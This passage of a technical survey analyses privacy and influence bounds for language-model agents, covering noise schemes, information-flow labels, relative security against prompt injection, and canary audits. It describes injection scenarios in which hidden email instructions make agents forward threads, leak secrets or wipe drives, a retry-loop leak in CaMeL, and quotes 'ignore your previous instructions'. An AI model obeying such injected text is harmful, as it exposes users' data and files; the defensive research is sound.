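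*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) builds test cases of this kind, in which no single agent can see the sensitive fact but someone can work it out by combining several agents' answers. The adversary receives a correct plan for questioning the agents, so a failure to leak can't be due to poor planning.

### Adding noise once or every time

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent uses the same private value many times. Its example is a medical agent that sends a patient's measurements to outside services. The usual defense adds fresh noise to a number each time the agent sends it, so sending a glucose reading to two services doubles the total ε.

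Sending a number calculated from the reading can be worse. Anshumaan and colleagues use a version of differential privacy in which the permitted ratio between output probabilities grows with the distance between two values, so a difference of d steps allows a ratio of e^(εd). Suppose the reading x lies between 1 and 100, and a service asks for 1/x. A change in x from 1 to 2 covers about 1% of its range, but the resulting change in 1/x covers 51% of the range of 1/x. Noise scaled to the range of 1/x therefore hides this change about 50 times less well than noise scaled to the range of x. For smaller changes near 1, this figure approaches 100.

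Their method, RootGuard, adds noise to each original value once, at the start. It calculates everything else from the noisy values and gives the same answer whenever a service repeats a request. By post-processing, further requests reveal nothing new, whatever formulas the service chooses. (The formal theorem, as printed, limits the attacker's advantage to a sum of exponentials that is always at least 1. This is no restriction, because an advantage can't exceed 1, but the post-processing argument doesn't depend on it.)

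The method was tested on eight clinical formulas, using health survey data from 200 men for each. The next table shows the average error in the final clinical score when ε = 0.1 per turn. Both methods have the same total budget in each row.

| Extra requests per private value | Fresh noise each time | Noise once, equal shares of the budget | Noise once, shares fitted to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
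| 1 | 20.5% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

RootGuard gets more accurate from row to row because the total budget grows with the number of turns. A larger budget means less noise on each original value, but also a weaker guarantee. The agent has to choose this total before the first request, so it needs a rough estimate of how many turns to expect.

In a separate test, both methods added the same amount of noise per value, and an attacker tried to reconstruct the originals. With fresh noise, the attacker's error fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16, or from 10.2% to 3.2% when the attacker also had an informed prior. With RootGuard, extra requests did not change the attacker's error. The accuracy comparison gave similar results in 21,600 sessions with a real agent running GPT-5.4 nano.

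The inbox agent could likewise rely on its note and never reopen the email, but it would have to decide on first reading what it might need later. For RootGuard, Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that the software recognizes every private value, and a value it missed would be sent without any noise.

### How a model can meet a bound and still copy

Near access-freeness, the copyright condition from the previous section, also fails under repeated use. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves, with two constructions, that a model can satisfy this condition and still reproduce its training texts word for word.

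The first exploits the method that trains two models on separate halves of the data and takes the minimum of their probabilities:

1. During training, each model also builds a lookup table. The table files every training text under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.
2. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the text filed under it. Otherwise, it answers normally.
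3. Only one of the two models has a given text in its table. When a user enters the description, this model returns the text with probability 1. The other answers normally and gives the text some tiny probability, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.
4. The minimum of the two distributions is then zero for every output except that text. Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 makes the text certain.

A summary of a children's book could thus be enough to obtain the whole book. The construction doesn't violate the original theorem, because the theorem lets the limit k depend on the prompt. Here k is 1,000 bits, which is just enough to turn a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ into certainty. An agent's designer should therefore be wary of a bound that the software calculates separately for each input, because it may be small for every ordinary email but very large for one written by an attacker.

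Cohen's second construction works even when k is fixed and very small. For example, the safe model might answer every prompt with a fair coin toss. The other model has memorized a book as a string of bits, and when a user asks for a particular bit, it gives the right answer with probability 0.536. This is only 1.072 times the safe model's 0.5, so k is 0.1 bits. But a user who asks for the same bit 10,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost always get it right. By repeating this for each bit, the user can recover the whole book.

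The limits on the separate answers can be added together, but the total is 1,000 bits for each bit of the book, so it rules out nothing. The total would also rule out nothing for an agent with a tight bound on each answer but no limit on the number of questions.

Training with differential privacy avoids both failures because it protects the whole model, and by post-processing that protection holds however many questions the user asks. Cohen proves that the chance of copying is then at most about e^ε·β·N, where N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data draws on and β limits the chance that the user would have copied a work even if the model had been trained without it. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The paper gives 10⁻⁶ for this case, which doesn't fit its formula. The proof also requires that no more than one item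 in the training data derives from any copyrighted work, since a second copy could otherwise remain in the training data after the first is removed.

### Allowing no influence at all

A stricter approach is to forbid untrusted text from affecting certain decisions. Noninterference means that an observer who sees only some of a program's outputs gets the same distribution of those outputs whatever the protected input contains. For these outputs, ε and δ are both zero at every step, so their sums stay zero and the guarantee doesn't weaken over a long rollout.

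Information-flow control uses labels to enforce noninterference. The software labels the email "untrusted" and gives the same label to anything it calculates from the email, including notes and copies. A tool that deletes files can then refuse any request with that label. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that checking only the final answer misses what an agent reveals through queries, memory and messages to other agents. Of the mechanisms the survey compares, only information-flow control covers both leaks that build up over several steps and leaks that build up over several sessions.

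It's easy to make mistakes when tracking labels. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe such a mistake in CaMeL, a well-known defense in which one model plans the work and a separate one reads untrusted text. Suppose a variable records whether a customer is rich. It starts as "true", and the program changes it to "false" only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and never labels the variable as secret. If a later step sends an email only when the variable is still "true", the email reveals that the balance is high.

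To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and checked their theorems about it with a proof assistant. A conversation with the model takes on the label of everything the program sends to it, and any code the model writes runs under that conversation's label. The proof therefore holds however the model responds to an email. A program can keep the email's label off its main conversation by asking about the email in a temporary copy and then discarding the copy, but the answer is still labelled "untrusted".

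The theorem's one exception is that protected text may affect whether the program finishes, for example by triggering a check that stops it. For two versions of the protected text, the total variation distance between the distributions of what an observer sees is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If the agent fails to finish in 10% of runs with one email and 4% with another, the bound is 0.07. If it always finishes with both, the two distributions are identical.

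Even this small exception can matter if an attacker can use it repeatedly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a policy check stops the program. Each stop can reveal one bit, so an attacker who can trigger enough retries could extract a whole secret. Another system, FIDES, has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that their influence is limited, though a single "yes" may be enough to delete a file.

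LLMbda has an override called endorsement, which lets a program explicitly treat an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement preserves the guarantee about secrets. In a banking test, two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded. A proof that the labels are correct doesn't show that the programmer chose the right rules for using them.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for an ordinary assistant that labels private records by owner. It checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the assistant recognizes a privacy risk. Across eight attacks, at most 3.3% of private items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal still uses a language model, isolated from the attacker's conversation, to judge whether a message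 reveals a protected record. The tests excluded hidden instructions such as "ignore your previous instructions".

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Plain noninterference is often too strict for a useful agent. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. An agent that can't act on anything in the email will ignore a true claim of approval as well as a false one.

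Noninterference is also a problem when the goal is to protect the user's data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Under noninterference, nothing an outsider receives could depend on the user's data, so the assistant couldn't do its job. The user could list exceptions, but each task would need its own list.

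Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, fixed before either reads any untrusted text, and the same security monitor checks their actions. The only difference is that the reference agent never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if hidden instructions don't let an attacker distinguish between values of the user's data that the attacker couldn't distinguish by sending messages to the reference agent.

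Under this definition, a hidden instruction may make the assistant send the calendar, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with an ordinary meeting request. It may not make the assistant send a password reset code, because no message would make the reference agent send one. The reference agent has a similar role to the baseline in an influence bound, but it still reads the email, so ordinary information such as a proposed date can affect the result as much as the task requires.

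The main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. Suppose that as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use. The agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. It doesn't require an estimate of how often the model obeys.

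A monitor may withdraw the agent's ability to send messages too late. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing that tool, an instruction hidden in the email can cause it to send the secret. Even withdrawing the tool right after the email is too late if the agent already remembers something private. Returning the tool later is also unsafe while the email is still in the context, so the monitor should wait for a fresh session that has kept nothing from the email.

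Dongol checked 25 small example agents with a proof assistant. Ten were secure against the attacks considered and nine leaked. Whether the other six were secure depended on factors such as whether the attacker could see refused requests or the timing of messages. One of these six requires the user to approve the exact text of each message, which is secure unless the attacker can observe timing. Approving only the use of the sending tool is not secure, because a hidden instruction can use up the approval first.

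The monitor makes some tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't reply to an email it has read if the monitor no longer lets it send messages. The definition doesn't count this as a failure because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that blocks everything would also count as secure under this definition.

Relative security can also permit a large leak. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a four-digit PIN once and says whether the guess is right, while a hidden instruction makes the real agent send the whole PIN. An attacker could have told any two PINs apart by guessing one of them with the reference agent, so the definition permits the leak. Dongol also gives a stricter version that rules out this leak by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowledge of the secret. Agents with the fence satisfy this version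 too.

Relative security does not cover systems of several agents, agents without a fixed plan, or an email that makes an agent delete a file without revealing anything. Noninterference can prevent such a deletion by letting only trusted text affect whether the agent deletes a file. But then a genuine emailed request from the file's owner also has no effect unless the program endorses it. An influence bound would still allow that request a limited effect. A designer could combine the two by letting only the user's instructions determine whether the agent has the delete tool, and bounding each email's influence over how the agent uses its other tools.

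## How can the bound be checked against the influence actually observed?

A proof gives an upper limit on an item's influence, while an experiment can only give a lower one. Suppose a designer proves that no email can multiply the probability of any action by more than e^ε, with ε = 4, and a tester then finds an email that makes forwarding four times as likely. The smallest ε that holds for this agent is between ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and 4. A more effective email would raise the lower limit, and a better proof would reduce the upper one. If the tester found an email that makes some action a hundred times as likely, which requires an ε of at least 4.6, the proof or the software would have to contain a mistake.

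### Scoring a single output

The context influence score of Flemings and colleagues needs only one output. For a token y, the score is

|ln p(y | full context) − ln p(y | context without the item)|

where both probabilities also depend on the text written so far. The score of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. In the inbox example, the agent forwards the thread with probability 0.08 when it has the email and 0.02 when it doesn't, so forwarding scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Archiving scores 0.69, although the email made archiving less likely.

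The score is well defined for a single output because both probabilities come from the model. The tester runs the model over the finished text again without the item and reads off the new probabilities, so there is no coupling to choose. For the same reason, the score only compares how probable the same action was in two contexts. It isn't a counterfactual, so it doesn't show which action the agent would have taken without the email.

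The score describes one item, one context and one output, so it is not a worst-case bound like ε, which has to cover all of them. For a single token, the score is a lower limit on ε, because any valid ε must cover that token. For a whole response, it can be too high to serve as a lower limit, because it adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs. In the coin-toss example from the section on long rollouts, the email changes each of 10,000 probabilities by about 1%. Every possible text has a score of about 100, but the log ratio for the text as a whole is usually between −0.5 and 1.5. Adding up the signed differences instead gives a lower limit for a whole text.

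### Influence on summaries and medical answers

Flemings and colleagues measured the influence of a whole document when models summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and when they answered questions about biomedical abstracts from the PubMedQA dataset. Each model wrote 1,000 responses per task, with at most 50 tokens each and a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the average score per response.

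| Model | News summaries | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 85.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 77.9 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.6 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.3 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 93.2 | 70.1 |

(A second table in the paper gives 85.2 for GPT-Neo on news, which is probably OPT's value copied by mistake.)

For Llama 3 8B, a score of 64.6 over 50 tokens means removing the article typically changes a token's probability by a factor of about 3.6. The score was higher after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It was also higher for summaries, which must draw on the article, than for questions the model can partly answer from what it learned in training.

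The first ten tokens of a response depended most on the document. This could matter for an agent that names its tool at the start of a command. Text near the beginning of the document also had more influence than text near the end, so Flemings and colleagues suggest putting sensitive passages last. The advice rests on averages over ordinary documents, and an attacker could look for a passage that has a strong influence even at the end.

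Comparing OPT with GPT-Neo tests whether the score separates the context's influence from what the model already knew. The two models are similar in size and design, but GPT-Neo's training data included PubMed abstracts and OPT's didn't. Counting copied text suggests that GPT-Neo leaks more of the abstracts. At least half the tokens came directly from the abstract in 54 of GPT-Neo's responses and 47 of OPT's. When the software amplified the abstract's effect, the counts were 206 and 151. By contrast, OPT's influence score was 18% higher than GPT-Neo's on PubMedQA, as it should be if GPT-Neo partly knew the abstracts already. But OPT's score was also 9% higher on the news articles, so training on the abstracts probably explains only part of the difference.

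Flemings and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't account for how confident a model is, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

### Recovering hidden names and dates

In an audit, an attacker sees the system's output and guesses something about the item. If the attacker detects the item in a share d of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in a share f of the others, then, with δ = 0,

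ε ≥ ln(d / f) and ε ≥ ln((1 − f) / (1 − d))

Both restate the error-rate limits from the section on distances. A careful auditor replaces d and f with the least favorable ends of their confidence intervals.

Thareja and colleagues used a slightly different game to test DP-Fusion, which limits how far marked text can move each token's distribution from the baseline. The attacker knows the model and receives the paraphrased court case, the original with one type of information removed, such as all the names, and five candidates for the missing text. The most successful attack picks the candidate that makes the paraphrase most probable. Other versions use only the paraphrase's least probable tokens.

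| Paraphrase made from | Success rate, range over five attacks |
|---|---|
| Full document, no protection | 46–63% |
| Redacted document | 27–29% |
| DP-Fusion, ρ = 0.01 | 26–27% |
| DP-Fusion, ρ = 0.10 | 29% |

Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but the attacks do better than that even when the paraphrasing model never saw the hidden text, presumably because the rest of the document makes some candidates more plausible. The realistic baseline is therefore about 28%, which DP-Fusion already matches. Thareja and colleagues suggest that blending makes DP-Fusion slightly safer than redaction at ρ = 0.01. But the percentages are consistent with 300 games, from 100 documents and three types of information, so the gap between 26.0% and 27.7% in the best-known attack is five games.

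This game is also a poor way to measure ε. With the redacted paraphrase as the baseline, a success rate of 63% implies an ε of only about 0.8, although the unprotected system has no limit. Even if the attacker had won all 300 games, the result would have supported an ε of only about 4.

### Detecting whether an example was present

Romijnders and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on Private PoEtry, which adds up clipped log-probabilities from separate examples. The attack scores each candidate example, and a high score means the example was probably in the context. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a member scores higher than a non-member, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

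| Task | No protection | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| DBPedia | 56.9% | 49.8% |
| TREC | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K, first digit only | 93.9% | 53.5% |

GSM8K is the most informative test because, without protection, the attack worked well there but had little success on the other tasks. With δ = 0, the error-rate limits imply that the AUC can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. Even an ε of 0.14 would allow the measured AUC of 53.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack uses the likelihood of the answers as a stand-in for what an observer could learn from the answers alone.

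### Audits with planted strings

An ordinary example may have little influence even if the system would let a stranger one have much more. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, therefore plant a "canary", a string designed to be easy to detect. The best one was a sequence of 64 random hexadecimal digits. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Replace one private example with the canary in a randomly chosen half of the runs.
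2. Ask the model a question whose answer depends on whether the canary is present. For a classification task, the model should answer with one label if it is and another if it isn't.
3. Guess from the private system's output whether the canary was there.
4. Convert the error rates into a lower limit on ε.

One audit tested the noisy voting and embedding methods of Wu and colleagues with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1. The auditor saw the noisy vote counts or the noisy average embedding, which reveal more than the final answer. For voting, the measured ε was between 0.54 and 0.74 when the stated ε was 1, but only about 2.0 when the stated ε was 8. These are estimates without confidence intervals, mostly from 100 runs.

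Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to splitting the examples among several model calls, because the audit was tight with only one call. But the way they calculate ε could explain much of the gap. They fix the false-alarm rate at 10%, so ln(d/f) can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.3 even if the attacker detects every canary. The other formula could give an ε of 8 only if the attacker missed the canary in fewer than about 3 of 10,000 runs.

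*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) avoids this problem by separating the model from the noise. It first runs the model thousands of times without noise and stores the results. It then adds fresh noise to the stored results 400,000 times, which takes very little computation. For methods with Gaussian noise, it also uses the known shape of that noise. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each vote count has a standard deviation of 0.85. A canary that moves one vote from one label to another shifts the noisy counts by about 1.7 standard deviations. The best possible attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate would detect it only 65% of the time, so ln(d/f) gives an ε of 1.9. From the same error rates, the auditor can calculate the distance between the bell curves of the noisy counts with and without the canary, then use that distance to calculate the full ε.

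The next table shows their lower limits at 95% confidence, averaged over five repetitions, for an auditor who can see the intermediate results. The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The first two methods classified news articles and the third summarized conversations.

| Stated ε | Noisy voting | Private PoEtry | Embedding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.76 | 2.84 |
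| 8 | 7.92 | 6.75 | 5.65 |
| 16 | 15.84 | 8.30 | 11.10 |

The proof for noisy voting is nearly tight, so better analysis can't make ε much smaller. Even when the attacker saw only the final answer, the measured ε was 7.88, against a stated 8. Private PoEtry doesn't use Gaussian noise, so its audit has to count errors directly, and the number of trials limits how large an ε the audit can show.

The audits also found two mistakes in the methods of Wu and colleagues. First, the standard formula for Gaussian noise adds too little noise when ε is large, and the measured ε was 17.3 when the stated one was 16. Second, the analysis of the embedding method assumed that replacing one example could move the average embedding by at most 1, but the correct limit is 2 divided by the number of groups. This mistake affects safety only when there is a single group, where the measured ε was 1.5 at a stated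 ε of 1 and about 25 at a stated ε of 16.

### Is the proof loose or the attack weak?

The proved ε for DP-Fusion ranges from 16 to 66, yet the attacks do no better than they do on redacted text. Part of the gap between the bound and the observed attack success comes from the proof, mainly from converting the Rényi bound to ε and δ. The corrected Rényi bound, applied directly to a 900-token paraphrase with eight groups and ρ = 0.01, limits an attacker with a baseline success rate of 28% to a success rate of at most 92%, which is still far above the observed 26%.

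The documents probably account for much of the rest. A name in a court case changes few of the tokens in a paraphrase, and it affects only one of eight blends. The bound must hold even when the hidden text changes every token, and the experiment contained no such document.

The attacks may also be weak, and other audits show that a weak attack can be misleading. Choi and colleagues tested a defense in which GPT-5 checked each answer for leaked examples. An ordinary injection telling the model to print its examples did no better than chance. The canary question still revealed, in practically every run, whether the canary was present, because its answer was a harmless-looking label. Their audit of Llama 3.1 8B was only 50% to 53% accurate, and they concluded that small models don't follow the audit's instructions well enough. Yet Xia and colleagues obtained their nearly tight results with the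 same model, using different tasks and a different query.

The measured ε also depends on the choice of test sentences. For the embedding method, Xia and colleagues searched for two answers whose embeddings were as far apart as possible. At a stated ε of 8, sentences written by a language model gave a measured ε of 4.3, and the best pair from the search gave 5.6. The embeddings of that pair were only about 1.5 apart, below the theoretical maximum of 2, which explains the remaining gap between 5.6 and 8.

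A similar search could show whether DP-Fusion's proved limit is tight. The auditor would write a document whose hidden text determines as many tokens as possible, use a single group and compute the divergence at each step. If the total came close to the limit, the proof would be tight and the court cases would just be easy to protect. The present results show only that these attacks recovered almost nothing from these paraphrases.

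### Why sampling can't certify a rare event

Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent with a certain email in its context wipes the shared drive less than once in a million runs. If the true probability of a wipe is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p = 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes about three million runs without a wipe. At one minute per run, that is 5.7 years of computing time, and a single wipe would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

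Those runs would cover only one email in one context, and an attacker can choose from more emails than anyone could test.

An influence bound reduces the testing needed because the tester only has to measure the baseline. If the agent never wipes the drive in three million baseline runs in a given context, and ε = 1 for the whole rollout, then no email in that context can raise the probability of wiping the drive above about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

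Large values of ε are also hard to confirm by counting. An ε of 16 allows a ratio of 8.9 million, so even an attacker who always detects the item would need about 27 million item-free runs without a false alarm to show that the ratio is that large. Sampling is much better at finding large effects. If an email raises the probability of wiping the drive to 1%, a wipe has a 95% chance of happening at least once in 300 runs.

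### Estimating the divergence of a whole text

Token probabilities contain more information than a count of what happened. An operator who can read them can estimate the distance between two distributions of whole texts:

1. Sample a text with the item in the context.
2. Run the model over the same text with the placeholder in the context.
3. For each token, subtract the second log-probability from the first, keeping the sign.
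4. Add up the differences. Call the total L.
5. Repeat with many sampled texts.

L is the log ratio of the text's two probabilities. Write P for the distribution with the item and Q for the baseline. Then

KL(P‖Q) = average of L

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − e^(−L))

smallest δ for a given ε, in this direction = average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))

In the inbox example, the KL divergence is 0.21 and the total variation is 0.30. At ε = ln 2, the third formula gives δ = 0.05, as in the first section. The average context influence score is 0.63, three times the KL divergence, because it adds the term for the drop in archiving, which the KL divergence subtracts.

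The operator can estimate the KL divergence with less noise by calculating it exactly from the two next-token distributions at each step and summing the results. In a rollout, the sum includes only the agent's own tokens. Both runs must use the same temperature and sampling rules as the real agent. If the text includes the agent's reasoning, the result is an upper limit on the divergence between its actions.

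A moderate number of samples usually gives good estimates of KL divergence and total variation. With 1,000 texts, the standard error for total variation is at most 0.016. This is far too coarse for a δ of 10⁻⁶, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is even harder to estimate because it depends on the average of e^L. Suppose an email raises an action's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴. This action adds 10 to that average, but 1,000 samples have a 90% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the estimated divergence would look small even though the true one is at least 2.3. No number of samples can put an upper limit on max-divergence, because the largest ratio may belong to an output that never appeared.

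The same log ratios can sometimes replace millions of baseline runs. If an email makes the agent wipe the drive in 80 of 1,000 rollouts, the operator can estimate the baseline probability of wiping the drive, even if it is one in a million, by adding up e^(−L) over those 80 rollouts, where L is each rollout's log ratio, and dividing by 1,000. But the estimate can miss ways of wiping the drive that are rare with the email and more common without it, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the baseline is safe.

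Many commercial models don't provide full token probabilities. For these models, the tester can collect outputs with and without the item, convert them into embeddings and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is tested on new outputs, half of them produced with the item, and labels a fraction a correctly, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the labels many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. A clear difference shows that the item has some influence, but finding none may only mean that the embeddings don't capture the change that matters. For example, a reply sent to the wrong address may have almost the same embedding as one sent to the right address.

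## How much capability must be given up?

An agent's actions often need to depend on the contents of an email. If a user asks the agent to add a train journey to their calendar and the departure time appears only in an email, reading that email has to make the agent far more likely to give the correct time. An influence bound limits such increases whether the answer is helpful or harmful, so it also limits how often the agent can answer correctly.

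### A ceiling on accuracy

Write p₁ for the probability of a right answer with the item in the context and p₀ for its probability without it. Applying the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy to the event "the agent answers correctly" gives

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

The same definition with the two contexts swapped, applied to wrong answers, gives

1 − p₁ ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − p₀ − δ)

Neither step depends on how the system works, so these limits hold for voting, blending, added noise and any future method.

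Suppose trains leave once an hour and only the email shows which one the user is taking. The baseline probabilities of the 24 departure times add up to at most 1, so the right time has an average baseline of at most 1/24. With δ = 0, a success rate of 95% therefore requires e^ε ≥ 0.95 × 24 = 22.8, or ε ≥ 3.13. An agent can reach this limit by giving the stated time in 95% of runs and one of the other 23 at random in the rest. If the bound must also hold when one email is replaced with another, ε must be at least 6.1.

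Now suppose the agent has to copy a six-digit code correctly with probability 0.95. There are a million possible codes, so ε must be at least ln 950,000 ≈ 13.8. But the same ε would let an email raise the probability of wiping a shared drive from one in a million to 0.95.

| What the agent reads from the email | Possible answers | Smallest ε for 95% success | Ceiling at that ε on an event with baseline 10⁻⁶ |
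|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Departure time | 24 | 3.1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0095 |
| Six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.95 |

Measuring the shift with a different distance doesn't help. If the baseline gives every code the same probability, copying the right one 95% of the time requires a Rényi divergence of order 2 of at least 13.7, or a total variation distance of about 0.95. The one-coin scheme could only copy the code that often by using the email in at least 95% of rollouts.

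Raising δ doesn't help either, because it adds no more than δ to the success rate. When an answer is impossible without the item, the success rate is at most δ. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) applies this to systems that show users their sources. If a document isn't in the collection, the system can't display it, so the probability of displaying it when it is there is at most δ, however large ε is. An agent under a useful bound therefore can't reliably show the email its answer came from.

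A bound on all outputs limits wanted and unwanted influence equally. The right code and the command to wipe the drive both have a baseline probability of one in a million, so the bound gives them the same maximum probability. An agent might copy codes reliably and never wipe a drive, but something other than the bound would have to prevent the wipe.

A more capable model can sometimes work with a smaller ε. For example, it might infer from the calendar that the user usually travels at nine, which raises p₀. Greater capability doesn't help when the model must output a random code, because no model can guess one.

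### Many documents or one

These limits apply to each item separately, so an answer that many documents support needs much less influence from each one. A verification code usually arrives in a single email, but if 14 emails contained it, the group rule implies that they could together have enough influence with ε = 1 each, and 100 emails could with ε = 0.14 each. Private PoEtry could classify text almost as well as an unprotected prompt because its examples all showed the same pattern and no single one was essential.

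The same difference matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Koga, Wu and colleagues tested a private version in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024), using two sets of 100 general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia as the collection. They left out every question with fewer than 20 relevant documents, because replacing one of so few documents could change the answer a lot, and a private method would probably fail. The results therefore don't cover questions that depend on a single document.

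Their method writes an answer one token at a time:

1. Retrieve 30 to 50 documents and put each in its own prompt.
2. Have the model propose the next token for each prompt, and once more with no document.
3. Check with a noisy count whether about half the prompts agree with the token proposed without a document. If they do, use that token and continue.
4. Otherwise, choose the token by a noisy vote and charge it to the budget.

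The third step saves budget on tokens that don't need the documents. In one illustration, a simpler version that votes on every token runs out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a", just before "novel", the word that would have answered the question.

The next table gives the accuracy of OPT 1.3B, a small older model, on the Trivia questions. Each figure is the best result across several settings.

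| Total ε for one answer | Vote on every token | Vote only where needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

The second method mostly outperformed a model without documents across the models and datasets once ε reached 10. At that setting, an attack designed to detect whether a particular document was in the collection did no better than chance. But an ε of 10 allows a document to multiply an output's probability by about 22,000, enough to raise it from one in a million to 2%. The method therefore starts to be useful at a level of ε where its formal protection against steering is weak.

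*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, 2026) reduces the loss of capability by extracting keywords. The software retrieves 80 documents, has the model answer from each one separately and counts how many answers contain each word. If a noisy test finds a clear gap between the most common words and the rest, the model receives those words along with the question. Otherwise, it answers without them. This suits the paper's test questions, most of which have answers of one to four tokens.

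Llama 3.2 3B answered 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, was 21.7 without documents. With private keywords, it was 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. The gain at ε = 2 is small enough to be chance, and at ε = 1 the method often did no better than using no documents. Results improved with model size. At ε = 3, a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters nearly matched ordinary retrieval, while the 1.5-billion version did better without keywords. Larger models may do better partly because they have memorized more of Wikipedia, which wouldn't help with a company's private files.

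SparsePay-RAG, the system in *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses no budget to decide when to consult the documents. It runs the model without the private text and checks how steadily the model's preference for a token builds up across its layers. If the model seems confident, the system uses that token. This saves budget, but the documents then can't correct a confident mistake. For example, if the model confidently predicts a train's usual departure time, an email about a change would have no effect.

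### Answering more than one question

The ε values of Koga and colleagues and of Tang and Wang each cover one answer. Under basic composition, the ε values of separate answers also add up, as *Private-RAG* (2025) confirms, so the total grows with every question. Zhang calculates that 100 answers with ε = 10 each and δ = 10⁻⁴ have a total ε of 1,000, and that even the best possible composition rule would reduce this by less than 0.0001. Tighter composition rules reduce the total substantially only when each answer has a small ε.

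One alternative, MURAG, gives each document its own budget and stops using the document when the budget runs out. In the experiments Zhang lists, ε = 10 and each document can be used in only one query. Under that limit, an agent would lose access to an email after one use, although it might need it again at the next step.

Another alternative is to write a synthetic collection once, under a single bound, and answer every question from it. DP-SynRAG does this with ε = 10 and δ = 0.001. Further questions do not loosen the bound, but no answer can use a detail that the synthetic collection lacks. A bound on each document should remove details such as a code that appears in only one original document.

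### DP-Fusion's reading test

DP-Fusion, which blends the model's predictions with and without the marked text, is designed for cases where one document matters. To test how much useful information it retains, Thareja and colleagues took 100 passages of 200 tokens each from their court cases. GPT-4o wrote a four-option multiple-choice question about each passage, and a model answered it from a paraphrase of the passage. The table compares the model's accuracy with the success of their best-known attack at identifying the hidden text among five candidates.

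| Source of the paraphrase | Right answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 98% | 62.7% |
| Redacted passage | 34% | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 37% | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 5 | 60% | 45.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 10 | 85% | 56.3% |

At a limit of 0.01, DP-Fusion answers only three more questions correctly than redaction does. At a limit of 10, it closes 80% of the accuracy gap between the redacted and full passages, but attack success also rises by 82% of the gap between them. We would expect this from the accuracy limit, because many of the questions are about the same details that the attacker wants.

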